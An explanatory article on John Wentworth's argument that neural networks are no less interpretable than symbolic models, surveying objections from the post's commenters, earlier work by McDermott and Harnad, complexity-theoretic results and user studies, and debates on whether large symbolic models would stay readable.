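# Wentworth's argument that neural networks are no less interpretable than symbolic AI

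## What did Wentworth argue?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), a short post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, John Wentworth argued that neural networks are no less interpretable than models that consist of logical rules, probabilities or diagrams of cause and effect. Interpreting a model means working out how it arrives at its output and what its parts stand for. Many people regard this as hard for neural networks and easy for the other models. Wentworth argued that the other models look clearer mainly because people have given their parts English names. Without those names, he argued, finding out what a part stands for is the same problem in both kinds of model.

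In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan (2022) introduced Wentworth as an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Abstraction here means dropping most of the detail about a system and keeping a summary that still allows predictions. *The Plan*, which describes this line of research and was updated in 2025, uses a gas as its example. Chaotic motion soon wipes out nearly all information about the individual molecules, so it is natural to track a few totals such as energy and volume. The post on interpretability also deals with how quantities inside a model correspond to things outside it.

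### Networks, nodes and labels

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. For example, if a unit with that function has connection strengths 2 and −3, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a sum and output of 0.5, while inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of −1 and an output of zero. A training procedure sets the strengths, starting from random values and gradually adjusting them over a great many examples to reduce the network's errors. The programmer ends up with a large set of numbers that work, but no list of what any unit stands for.

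A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. Each variable has a table of probabilities that shows how it depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. Bayesian networks are one kind of symbolic model, as are logical rules and program code. Symbolic models have discrete parts that a person can in principle write down one at a time. Wentworth took his example from the work of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these diagrams. In the example, season has arrows to rain and to sprinkler, since it rains more in spring and people water more in summer. Rain and sprinkler both have arrows to wet pavement, which has an arrow to slipperiness.

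Each variable in such a diagram is a node, and so is each unit in a neural network. A label is the human-readable name on a node, such as "rain" or "sprinkler".

Three of Pearl's nodes are enough to show what the labels do and don't contribute. In this example, with illustrative numbers, it rains with probability 0.3 and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.4. The season is left out so that the two are independent. The pavement is wet with probability 0.99 if it has rained and the sprinkler has run, 0.9 with rain only, 0.8 with the sprinkler only, and 0.05 with neither.

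| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of this pair | Probability of wet, given the pair | Probability of the pair and wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.1188 |
| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.1620 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.2240 |
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.0210 |

The last column adds up to 0.5258, the overall probability of a wet pavement. Suppose someone sees that the pavement is wet. The two rows with rain contribute 0.1188 + 0.1620 = 0.2808, so

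P(rain | wet) = 0.2808 / 0.5258 ≈ 0.53.

Rain has gone from 0.3 to a little better than even. Now the same person learns that the sprinkler is on. Only the first and third rows remain possible, and

P(rain | wet, sprinkler) = 0.1188 / (0.1188 + 0.2240) ≈ 0.35.

The sprinkler is enough to account for the water, so the wet pavement is now only weak evidence of rain. Statisticians call this explaining away. A sensible person would reason the same way, which is much of the reason these models seem so easy to understand.

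Renaming the nodes doesn't change these results, because the names aren't used in the calculation. If rain becomes "x7Qf", sprinkler becomes "m2Lk" and wet becomes "b9Tz", and the tables stay the same, then P(x7Qf | b9Tz) is still 0.2808 / 0.5258, or about 0.53, and it still falls to about 0.35 when m2Lk is also given. Two networks with the same arrows and tables give the same answer to every corresponding question, whatever their nodes are called.

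A reader can now get less out of it. Wentworth made the same swap with Pearl's diagram and remarked that it now looked a lot less interpretable. He also pointed out that the same mathematics could describe something else. The season affects both room temperature and exercise, which both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much work he gets done the next day. The arrows are the same as in Pearl's diagram, so a reader with only the arrows and the tables couldn't tell whether they described a pavement or a night's sleep.

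### The premises and the conclusion

Laid out in steps, the argument of the post is this:

1. A model's calculations ignore its labels.
2. To interpret a model is to connect its internal parts to the things outside it that they stand for.
3. Without the labels, that task is the same for a "tree" variable in a symbolic model as for a "tree" neuron in a neural network, and people are no better at it in the one case than in the other.
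4. So neither kind of model is ahead in interpretability.

The sprinkler calculation is nearly all the support the first premise needs. One commenter under the post objected that the data come with labels too, and that stripping them turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one. That fairly describes what the modeller loses, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, which is all the first premise is about.

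For the third premise, Wentworth describes success in a neural network as finding a neuron that "robustly lights up specifically in response to trees". He grants that single neurons are probably the wrong place to look, and that much depends on the word "robustly". To check such a neuron, a researcher might feed the network pictures of oaks in leaf, oaks in January, lamp posts and green cars, and see whether the neuron activates for the oaks and not for the other objects. If a symbolic model has a node labeled "tree", the label gives the researcher a first guess, which the bare neuron doesn't, but the researcher still has to check that guess in the same way. A commenter brought up a hand-written tree detector that merely looks for green pixels. Its code is readable, but by Wentworth's standard it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because it detects green.

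The premise looks weaker where a person has built the node for a purpose. An engineer who connects the "sprinkler" node to a sensor on the valve has done more than name it. When a commenter raised this worry, Wentworth replied that variables in large handwritten programs also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs can be seen this way. For example, a variable called "temperature_celsius" keeps its name after somebody replaces the sensor with one that reports Fahrenheit. But he added that the problem is much more severe in automatically generated systems of the same size. This concession means that the third premise holds best when both models come from data, and less well when one comes from data and the other from a careful engineer. Wentworth also argued that nobody could hand-code a symbolic model to solve the problems that neural networks solve, so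 the fair comparison is between two models that an automatic process has built.

The argument depends on its second premise, which is a definition. Wentworth anticipated the objection that it is unfair to blame a causal model for failing at something it was never meant to do, since the model is useful and matching its symbols to objects in the world is a different job. He agreed, but replied that this different job is "exactly what interpretability is all about". He gives no further argument for this in the post, only the example of the tree neuron.

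Interpretability can reasonably mean more than being able to say what each part of a model stands for (naming interpretability). It can also include being able to follow how the parts combine to give the output, whatever they are called (structural interpretability). The renamed sprinkler network has lost the first but keeps some of the second. Anyone can see that x7Qf and m2Lk both feed into b9Tz, and can work out that once b9Tz is known, evidence for one counts against the other. If interpretability includes this kind of understanding, as those who object on grounds of structure insist, then the premises support only the claim that neither kind of model is ahead in naming interpretability, which is narrower than the claim in the post's title.

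Wentworth's argument does not depend on the size of the model. Wentworth's example has five nodes, and having five billion would not change whether the premises are true. The separate claim that a symbolic model as capable as a large neural network would be just as unreadable comes mostly from the discussion under the post.

Wentworth closes by saying one could argue that it is fortunate that neural networks are becoming more capable than the alternatives, because it is at least obvious that nobody knows what is going on inside them. With a symbolic model, people see a node labeled "sprinkler" and think they know what the node means, even though the label is only decorative. A node with no label doesn't give them that false impression.

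### McDermott's names and Harnad's symbols

The complaint about decorative words is almost as old as the programs it applies to. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and ridiculed habits that he thought were making it disreputable. He called one of these habits the wishful mnemonic. Paine (2009), in a later summary for programmers with the same title, explains this as naming a piece of a program after what its author would like it to do instead of what it does. Paine adds that McDermott admitted to the same faults.

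*danger of suggestive terminology* reproduces a passage in which McDermott traces the habit to ordinary programming, where naming things by their purpose is a great help, as when a routine that sorts is called "sort". Such names cause trouble when the purpose is something like understanding, which nobody knows how to program. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central part of the passage, where McDermott writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can persuade anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

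That is the same test as Wentworth's random strings, 46 years earlier. Wentworth alludes to the period when he calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", since much early AI programming was done in Lisp. The idea had also circulated on LessWrong for years, notably in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Dreams of AI Design", which *danger of suggestive terminology* recommends on the same point.

Later writers who build on McDermott give some reason to doubt the closing remark about luck, though. Mitchell finds wishful mnemonics throughout the neural-network era, beginning with the words "neural" and "learning". She quotes a lead researcher on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, saying that at one point in a match it "thought it would win". She argues that such shorthand can shape how even experts see their systems, though she offers examples and no measurements. So unlabeled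 units may keep people modest about the units but not about the whole system. Researchers can also add labels to units, for example by writing "tree detector" beside a promising neuron.

Wentworth's other forerunner came from psychology. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked whether a mind could be a symbol system, meaning a set of tokens that a machine combines by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. An observer can read such a system as being about horses or chess, but that reading is "parasitic", in Harnad's word, on meanings in the observer's head. The symbol grounding problem is to explain what links a symbol to the thing it stands for. Harnad illustrated it with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though people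 who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, since each string of meaningless marks would lead only to more of them.

Harnad, who cites McDermott's paper, also suggested in a footnote that programmers who read too much into their own work should perhaps write their code in Chinese, so that familiar words wouldn't tempt them. This is the same idea as using the random strings.

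On neural networks, however, Harnad seems to contradict Wentworth. He lists avoiding the grounding problem among their strengths, as long as they aren't meant to be symbol systems. A network that has learned to recognise horses from images has a causal link to horses without an observer supplying one. Harnad therefore proposed a hybrid in which networks would connect basic symbols such as "horse" and "stripes" to sensory input, and symbols built from these would inherit the connection. "Zebra" would be "horse" combined with "stripes", so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one.

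Harnad and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Harnad asks whether a link between symbol and object exists inside the system, independently of any observer. He says this is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general, which can make do with useful output. Wentworth asks whether a person can find out what the link is. A neural network might easily have such a link without anyone being able to identify it. For example, training may have tied a group of its units firmly to trees without any researcher knowing which group.

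Wentworth goes beyond McDermott and Harnad by comparing two kinds of model to see which a person could read more easily. McDermott wanted researchers to justify the flattering names in their own programs, and Harnad wanted a theory of how symbols get their meaning. Wentworth holds labelled nodes and unlabelled neurons to the same standard. By that standard, a designer who chooses a symbolic model because its nodes have readable names still has to check every node.

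## What makes a model understandable besides its labels?

Many commenters on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* didn't accept that interpreting a model only means connecting its parts to things in the world. They said other things also help a person understand a model, such as knowing where a variable gets its value or being able to follow the steps to an answer. Wentworth partly conceded these points but still argued that the central problem is the same for every kind of model.

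### Measured and latent variables

Data usually come with names because somebody collected them. A column headed "rain" probably came from a rain gauge, and the gauge connects the numbers to the weather even if someone renames the column. One commenter, who had trained a fairly simple neural network to approximate a physical system, applied this to Pearl's diagram. The value of "season" might come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a landscaping schedule or a sensor on the valve. If someone replaced the names with random strings, an engineer could still trace each node to its source and work out what it stood for. That is far easier than interpreting a neuron, so the objection succeeds for measured variables.

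Neural networks have measured variables too, but these make up a smaller share of the model. The inputs of an image classifier are the brightness values of pixels, and its output categories come from people who labeled the training pictures "cat" or "tree". An engineer could measure all five nodes in Pearl's diagram, while almost every unit in a large network lies between the measured inputs and the output.

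A latent variable is a node whose value the model infers and nobody measures. Symbolic models can have these as well, particularly when a program learns the model from data. Suppose a researcher notes each day whether the pavement is wet and whether people are carrying umbrellas. The pavement is wet on 41% of days, there are umbrellas on 31%, and both happen on 23%. A learning program accounts for the connection with one hidden node that has an arrow to each of the two. It could arrive at either of these versions (the numbers are invented):

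| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hidden node is on | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability of wet pavement if it is on | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Probability of wet pavement if it is off | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of umbrellas if it is on | 0.80 | 0.604 |
| Probability of umbrellas if it is off | 0.10 | 0.016 |

Both versions reproduce the researcher's figures exactly. For days with a wet pavement and umbrellas, version A gives 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23, and version B gives 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.604 + 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.016 = 0.23. The hidden node, which the researcher may want to call "rain", is on for 30% of days in version A and 50% in version B, and the data give no reason to prefer either version. Measuring a third variable would usually settle the numbers, apart from which of the two states counts as "on", but not whether the node stands for rain, dark clouds or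 a gloomy forecast. To find that out, the researcher would have to compare the node's inferred values with separate records of each. One would test a neuron the same way, so Wentworth's argument still holds for latent variables.

### Following a decision tree

One commenter, a program-synthesis researcher, called the post idle speculation and asked which systems Wentworth had in mind. (Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits given data or a specification.) The researcher offered some counterexamples, including Deep3, which the researcher said matched the best character-by-character language models of its day. The main counterexample was Osbert Bastani's work on decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about an input, in which each answer determines the next question or the final verdict.

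In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) built decision trees that imitate more complicated models. Their method only needs to be able to run the complicated model on chosen inputs. It starts with a tree that gives every input the same output. It then generates new inputs that would reach a given point in the tree, runs the complicated model on them, and adds the question that best separates the model's outputs. It repeats this to grow the tree, and because it can generate as many inputs as it needs, the deeper branches don't run short of data.

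Their main example was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained to predict diabetes risk from 384 features of 404 patients. The tree that imitated it had 31 nodes, 15 of them questions. Another commenter pointed out that a random forest isn't a neural network. The program-synthesis researcher acknowledged the mistake and cited a later paper by Bastani that does something similar for neural networks.

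The 2017 paper includes five small neural networks, with mixed results. On a set of skin-disease cases, the tree agreed with the network almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. On student grades, the mean squared difference between the tree's predictions and the network's was 4.27, compared with 0.40 for a random forest on the same data. The network's difference is large, given that its own mean squared error was 6.60. Reading a tree that matches the network this poorly doesn't reveal much about the network.

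Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the diabetes tree. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about the tree and about a rule list, which is a single chain of if-then-else rules. One question required students to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients on arthritis medication. 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree, although the tree was the larger model. Both models had plain English names throughout, so labels are unlikely to explain the gap, and how the parts fit together seems to matter in its own right. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to adapt each question to its model.

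The terms "structural interpretability" and "naming interpretability" come from a commenter who works on probabilistic programming, in which people write statistical models as programs. Another commenter wanted to reserve "interpretable" for models that humans can reason about without running black-box experiments on them. By that definition, a small tree is clearly more interpretable than a neural network, whatever the tree's nodes stand for.

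The diabetes tree also contains a good example of the problem that worried Wentworth. One of its questions is whether the patient has "dermatophytosis of nail", a fungal infection. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classifies those with this or any of several other diagnoses as low risk, and the rest as high risk. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes. The physician suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have recommended ways to reduce their risk. The researchers checked and found that, in this group, patients with no previous visit did have a higher risk than patients with one.

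The label was correct, since the variable did record nail infections, but the model probably used it as evidence of a visit to the doctor. Someone who knew where the variable came from could still have missed this. The researchers noticed it because they could follow the branches and because the names were readable enough for a physician to find them odd.

One sceptic of the tree example replied that a decision tree big enough to approximate GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, wouldn't be very interpretable either. A person could trace any decision back through the tree, but would struggle to predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. Prediction would be harder still if the tree solved problems in steps, feeding its own output back in. The program-synthesis researcher answered that being able to trace a decision is an advantage over neural networks, and that the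 same complaint applies to any large software system.

They were partly discussing different things, since one meant explaining a past decision and the other meant predicting a future one. Anyone can trace a neural network's decision too, by writing down every multiplication. But that trace includes nearly every unit in the network, while a patient's path through the diabetes tree passes through at most 15 questions and usually fewer. A tree that large would lose some of this advantage, because a single path could be very long.

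### Separate jobs and known algorithms

Another commenter thought that how understandable a model is depends a lot on how people produce its parts. The commenter's example was lane detection in a self-driving car. Engineers can train one part of the system to find lane boundaries, score it for accuracy, and pass its output to a separate planner. This means they keep comparing a particular variable with real lanes, which makes it somewhat like a measured variable. Alternatively, they can train a single network end to end, from the camera to the steering wheel, and score only the driving. Nothing inside that network has to represent lanes, and training will keep any quantity that helps with steering.

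End-to-end training can weaken a connection engineers built. The commenter who traced "sprinkler" to a valve sensor pointed out that a trained network might learn to override the sensor's signal. This could make the system more robust if the sensor fails, but it may be hard to tell from the network when the override happens.

The commenter with the lane example also argued that if a system relies mainly on separate inference and planning steps, its model of the world can probably be much smaller, with simpler concepts, than a neural network that performs equally well. This design may greatly reduce performance, though, because end-to-end training is powerful. Wentworth definitely agreed quantitatively, saying that for the same system, a probabilistic model built this way would be more interpretable. But he thought the vast majority of the work was still in finding out how the internal parts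 correspond to the world, so the problem was basically the same qualitatively. The commenter accepted that with a *learned* probabilistic model the difference is mostly one of degree, and wasn't sure that it was large.

Another advantage of Bayesian networks is that people know what algorithm the system runs on them. One commenter agreed that big blobs of nodes aren't very legible, but argued that a fixed inference algorithm limits what the system can do with them, which leaves less room for dangerous computations and less for people to inspect. Wentworth restated the argument as a thought experiment in which researchers discover that a neural network is running a particular Bayesian inference algorithm on some big Bayesian network. He said this would be a huge amount of progress in interpretability, even if the Bayesian network itself were still pretty uninterpretable, and that anyone who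 uses a Bayesian network directly starts with that step done. He accepted the argument "at least partially", but said that the neural network and the Bayesian network, compared without the inference algorithm, have basically the same structure, since both are circuits that restrict which parts can affect which.

This concession seems more damaging than Wentworth allowed. In the sprinkler example, anyone who knows the algorithm can explain why the probability of rain drops, even if the nodes are named with random strings. With a neural network, people know the arithmetic each unit performs but not what the network as a whole computes. If finding that out would be huge progress in interpretability, then interpretability can't consist only of connecting parts to things in the world, because the discovery wouldn't connect any node to anything.

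### How hard are the questions?

Another way to approach "degree or kind" is to ask how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this for three classes of models that take yes-or-no features as input and output yes or no. The first class generalizes decision trees by letting branches merge. The second consists of perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, which add up weighted inputs and output yes if the total reaches a threshold. The third consists of multilayer networks, which have further layers of units between the inputs and the output.

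One of their questions is whether changing at most *k* features of an input would change the output. Suppose a perceptron for loan applications gives 3 points for a job, 2 for owning a home and −4 for a past default, and approves any total of at least 2. An applicant with all three scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and is refused. Without the default the total would be 5, so one change is enough. A perceptron with a thousand features is no harder to check in principle, because one can rank the features by how far changing each would move the total towards the other verdict, then change the top *k*. For a decision tree, one starts with the verdicts at the bottom and works up, noting at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the other verdict.

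These shortcuts fail for multilayer networks, because two changes that do nothing separately may reverse the output together. With 100 features there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of them. Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete for these networks. This means that a proposed set of changes is quick to check, but that no algorithm can always answer the question in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. They obtained these results for four questions:

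| Question | Tree-type models | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer features guarantee the output by themselves? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features guarantee the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

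P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in time that grows as a fixed power of the model's size. The class coNP is like NP, except that "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, are quick to check. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to questions such as whether an applicant would have got the same decision even with a lower income. These questions are also easier to answer for perceptrons and tree-type models than for multilayer networks.

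Each of the four questions in the table falls in a lower complexity class for the tree-type models than for multilayer networks. But three of the four are easy for perceptrons, which are neural networks, so the results don't divide symbolic models from neural networks. Difficulty also varies among deeper networks. Barceló and colleagues showed that, with some restrictions on the weights and a standard type of assumption, the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

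What makes multilayer networks hard is that they can imitate any logical formula, and Bayesian networks can do this too. To build such a Bayesian network, give each input of the formula a node that is true with probability 1/2. Then give each "and", "or" and "not" a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. With *n* inputs,

P(final node is true) = (number of input combinations that make the formula true) / 2ⁿ.

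The formula "rain or sprinkler, but not both" is true in two of the four possible combinations, so its probability is 1/2 if all four are equally likely. A method that could compute this probability for every formula could also determine whether a formula is ever true, which was the first problem shown to be NP-complete. Exact inference in general Bayesian networks is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. It is quick for small diagrams like Pearl's, but the known algorithms may take too long to be practical on large, highly connected ones, so engineers have to use approximations.

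So the formal results support a difference in kind between decision trees and deep networks, but not between symbolic models and neural networks in general. They also measure difficulty relative to the size of the model. To decide whether the number of yeses among 20 features is odd, an ordinary decision tree has to check every feature on every path, so it has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. A neural network can do the same job with about 20 units between input and output. Questions about the tree are easy relative to its size, but that doesn't help a person much when the tree is that large.

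Barceló and colleagues note that their results concern the worst case and depend on which questions one asks, and they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their measure also ignores names, so a decision tree whose features are named with random strings gets the same score as one whose features are named with English words. The results therefore apply only to structural interpretability.

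### What people do with a model they can see into

An algorithm can answer those questions without anyone understanding the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested people directly, with 3,800 participants. They estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, and others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the names and values of all eight, and the predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments. The experiments therefore varied how much of the model's workings people could see while keeping the labels constant.

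People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

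The likely cause was too much information. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the difference between clear and black-box models nearly disappeared. In the third, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

The participants in the apartment experiments were laypeople guessing prices with a small model, and an engineer who spends a month checking a safety system may do better. The graduate students in Bastani's study did well with the diabetes tree, but they were asked what the tree did, and the apartment experiments also found that seeing a model's workings helps people answer that kind of question. Noticing that a model is wrong takes some knowledge of the world outside it. The diabetes researchers had a physician, who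 knew that a nail infection was a strange reason to put someone at low risk.

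## Would a symbolic model still be readable if it were as capable as a large neural network?

The diabetes tree had only 15 questions, and people may find symbolic models readable mainly because the ones they have seen are about that small. According to this argument from size, a symbolic model as capable as a large neural network would be unreadable too.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the point years before Wentworth's post. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), he wrote that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what is reasonable, but Lipton thought human capacity is so limited that this might change the size limit for a transparent model by only a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision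 trees aren't inherently interpretable, and that large enough ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) had already questioned whether deep networks are any harder to interpret than linear models on large data sets with many correlated features. Correlation matters because the weight on one feature depends on which others are in the model. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A person can probably work out why in a model with four features, but not in one with a million.

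### Five parameters or a trillion

In a comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared how many unlabeled parameters a symbolic model and a neural network would need to solve the same problem. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, such as connection strengths or entries in a probability table. Byrnes thought it plausible that the symbolic model generally needs far fewer. If it needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is obviously more interpretable and Wentworth's title is wrong. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, basically nobody can interpret either, so calling the network less interpretable may still be literally true but gives the wrong impression.

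The network is a thousand times larger in both cases. What changes is how the sizes compare with a human life, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone spends one minute on each part of a model and never sleeps:

| Parts | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes |
| 5,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 billion | 1,900 years |
| 1 trillion | 1.9 million years |
| 1 quadrillion | 1.9 billion years |

A thousand people could examine a billion parts in about two years if each part made sense separately, but they would need more time to find out how the parts work together.

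Byrnes agreed with the post's main point but thought its title was too strong. He suggested "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" instead. He also thought Wentworth should have distinguished today's probabilistic programs, which typically have a handful of readable parameters, from programs scaled up to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He expected the scaled-up programs to have billions of unlabeled nodes and connections inferred from data.

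One commenter questioned whether M would be smaller at all, expecting flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as neural networks. The programs could be much smaller only if people already understood the process being modeled well enough to constrain the model, as in physics experiments, or if the data were so noisy that a simple model captured all there was to learn. Neither seems likely for a model that has to learn about the world in general.

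### Handwriting, simulators and the whole world

The probabilistic-programming researcher who distinguished structural from naming interpretability was more optimistic than Byrnes. In most of the program-synthesis systems the researcher knew of, people design the set of programs that the computer searches, so the programs it finds are made of pieces that mean something to them. One such system finds programs that draw handwritten characters. Another finds descriptions of a series of measurements, and a person can tell from them whether the series has a trend, a cycle or a sudden change. Researchers were also already using language models to restore meaningful names to deliberately obscured code, and the same technique might work on programs that a computer finds.

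Byrnes accepted that the handwriting model was readable. He was worried about a program that models the whole world, from the usual color of tires to the kind of math problem where a particular inequality is worth trying. That program might be a billion times more complicated, and he expected its structure to stop being readable before it reached that size. He also asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses when he thinks about math. Byrnes agreed that neural networks would be even worse, but he thought symbolic models also needed urgent work on interpretability and didn't see them as the solution.

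The writer Gwern Branwen offered a rule: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." The researcher's counterexamples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software RenderMan, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no single person fully understands any of these programs, but people designed them and keep improving them. Byrnes agreed that the rule was an exaggeration and proposed changing the ending to "too simple to be sufficient for AGI."

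The simulators are good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. Teams of engineers divided the work into parts with known functions, and an engineer can change one part without understanding the rest. But rendering software contains the laws of optics, while an artist supplies the tire and makes it black. A general model of the world has to contain the tire too, and everything else an artist knows. The researcher acknowledged that automating the engineers' work is the difficult part, and that program synthesis was still at an early stage. Wentworth's point about drifting variables also applies to large human-written programs such as these simulators.

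In a later discussion, Byrnes compared an image classifier with 100 million connection strengths to one made of 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He thought the code was obviously less inscrutable, but not by a huge amount. The other participant answered that people can prove things about code more easily, and can have a computer simplify it without changing what it does. Byrnes replied that simplification has a limit, because people can recognize at least tens of thousands of kinds of object, and a program that does the same must store what each kind looks like.

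### Does the complexity come from the world?

If Byrnes is right about the image classifier, much of the difficulty of understanding a model comes from what the model has to know. The writer 1a3orn argued for this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). The title refers to the large tables of numbers in a neural network, which many people on LessWrong blamed for making AI hard to understand. 1a3orn pointed out that researchers had fully worked out some small networks, and had found single neurons in larger ones that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism. They hadn't worked out most of GPT-4, which was trained on a huge range of human writing. But 1a3orn thought that any other kind of model that predicted all this text equally well would obviously be no simpler.

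Nobody has tested this prediction, because no symbolic model predicts text as well as a large neural network does. A model of nearly everything people write about plausibly has to be complicated, but some such models could still be easier to read than others, because the same knowledge can be well or badly organized.

Cole Wyeth made a related argument in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he described as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He thought a fairly short algorithm for intelligence could be written, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Language models are already highly complicated, though the procedure that trains them is fairly simple. He also suggested that deep knowledge may look random from outside, just as a file compressed as far as possible looks random to anyone without the program that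 unpacks it.

For mathematical support, Wyeth cited a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads any finite beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol, and its own complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. A predictor *learns to predict* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proved that there is a constant *c* such that, for every *n* and every predictor *p*:

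If *p* can learn to predict every sequence of complexity at most *n*, then K(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor by running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last symbol it read, the defeating sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is very simple. In general, a program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence has complexity at most K(*p*) + *c*. If *p* can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, the defeating sequence must have complexity above *n*. Therefore *n* < K(*p*) + *c*, which is the theorem.

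This holds even with unlimited data and computing time, but it applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a certain complexity. Legg also showed that a trivial predictor can learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short program that predicts the actual world well. It also doesn't show that a long program has to be unreadable, since a telephone directory is long and hard to compress, but anyone can look up a number in it.

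### Which parts would people need to read?

In August 2025 Byrnes asked what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, meant when he complained that modern AI is inscrutable. Byrnes thought it unrealistic to expect the programmers of a better system to write facts such as "tires are usually black" into its source code, and doing so would make the code horribly complicated anyway. If they don't, the code must define an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which Yudkowsky considers inscrutable.

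Several people replied that a better system wouldn't need readable facts. Its learning algorithm might store concepts in a known format, and people might know how the system uses those concepts to form beliefs and choose actions, even if it had a billion of them. Bayesian networks have a similar advantage because their inference algorithm is known.

Another commenter compared the problem to computer security. Engineers make software secure by restricting how they build it, because it is extremely hard to prove that an arbitrary existing program is safe. It can be hard to prove things about even very simple systems. The commenter's example was the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one, and which remained unproven despite an enormous amount of work. The aim would be to use methods that never produce programs containing such problems.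 The commenter thought these methods probably exist, but didn't describe one that could produce a capable AI.

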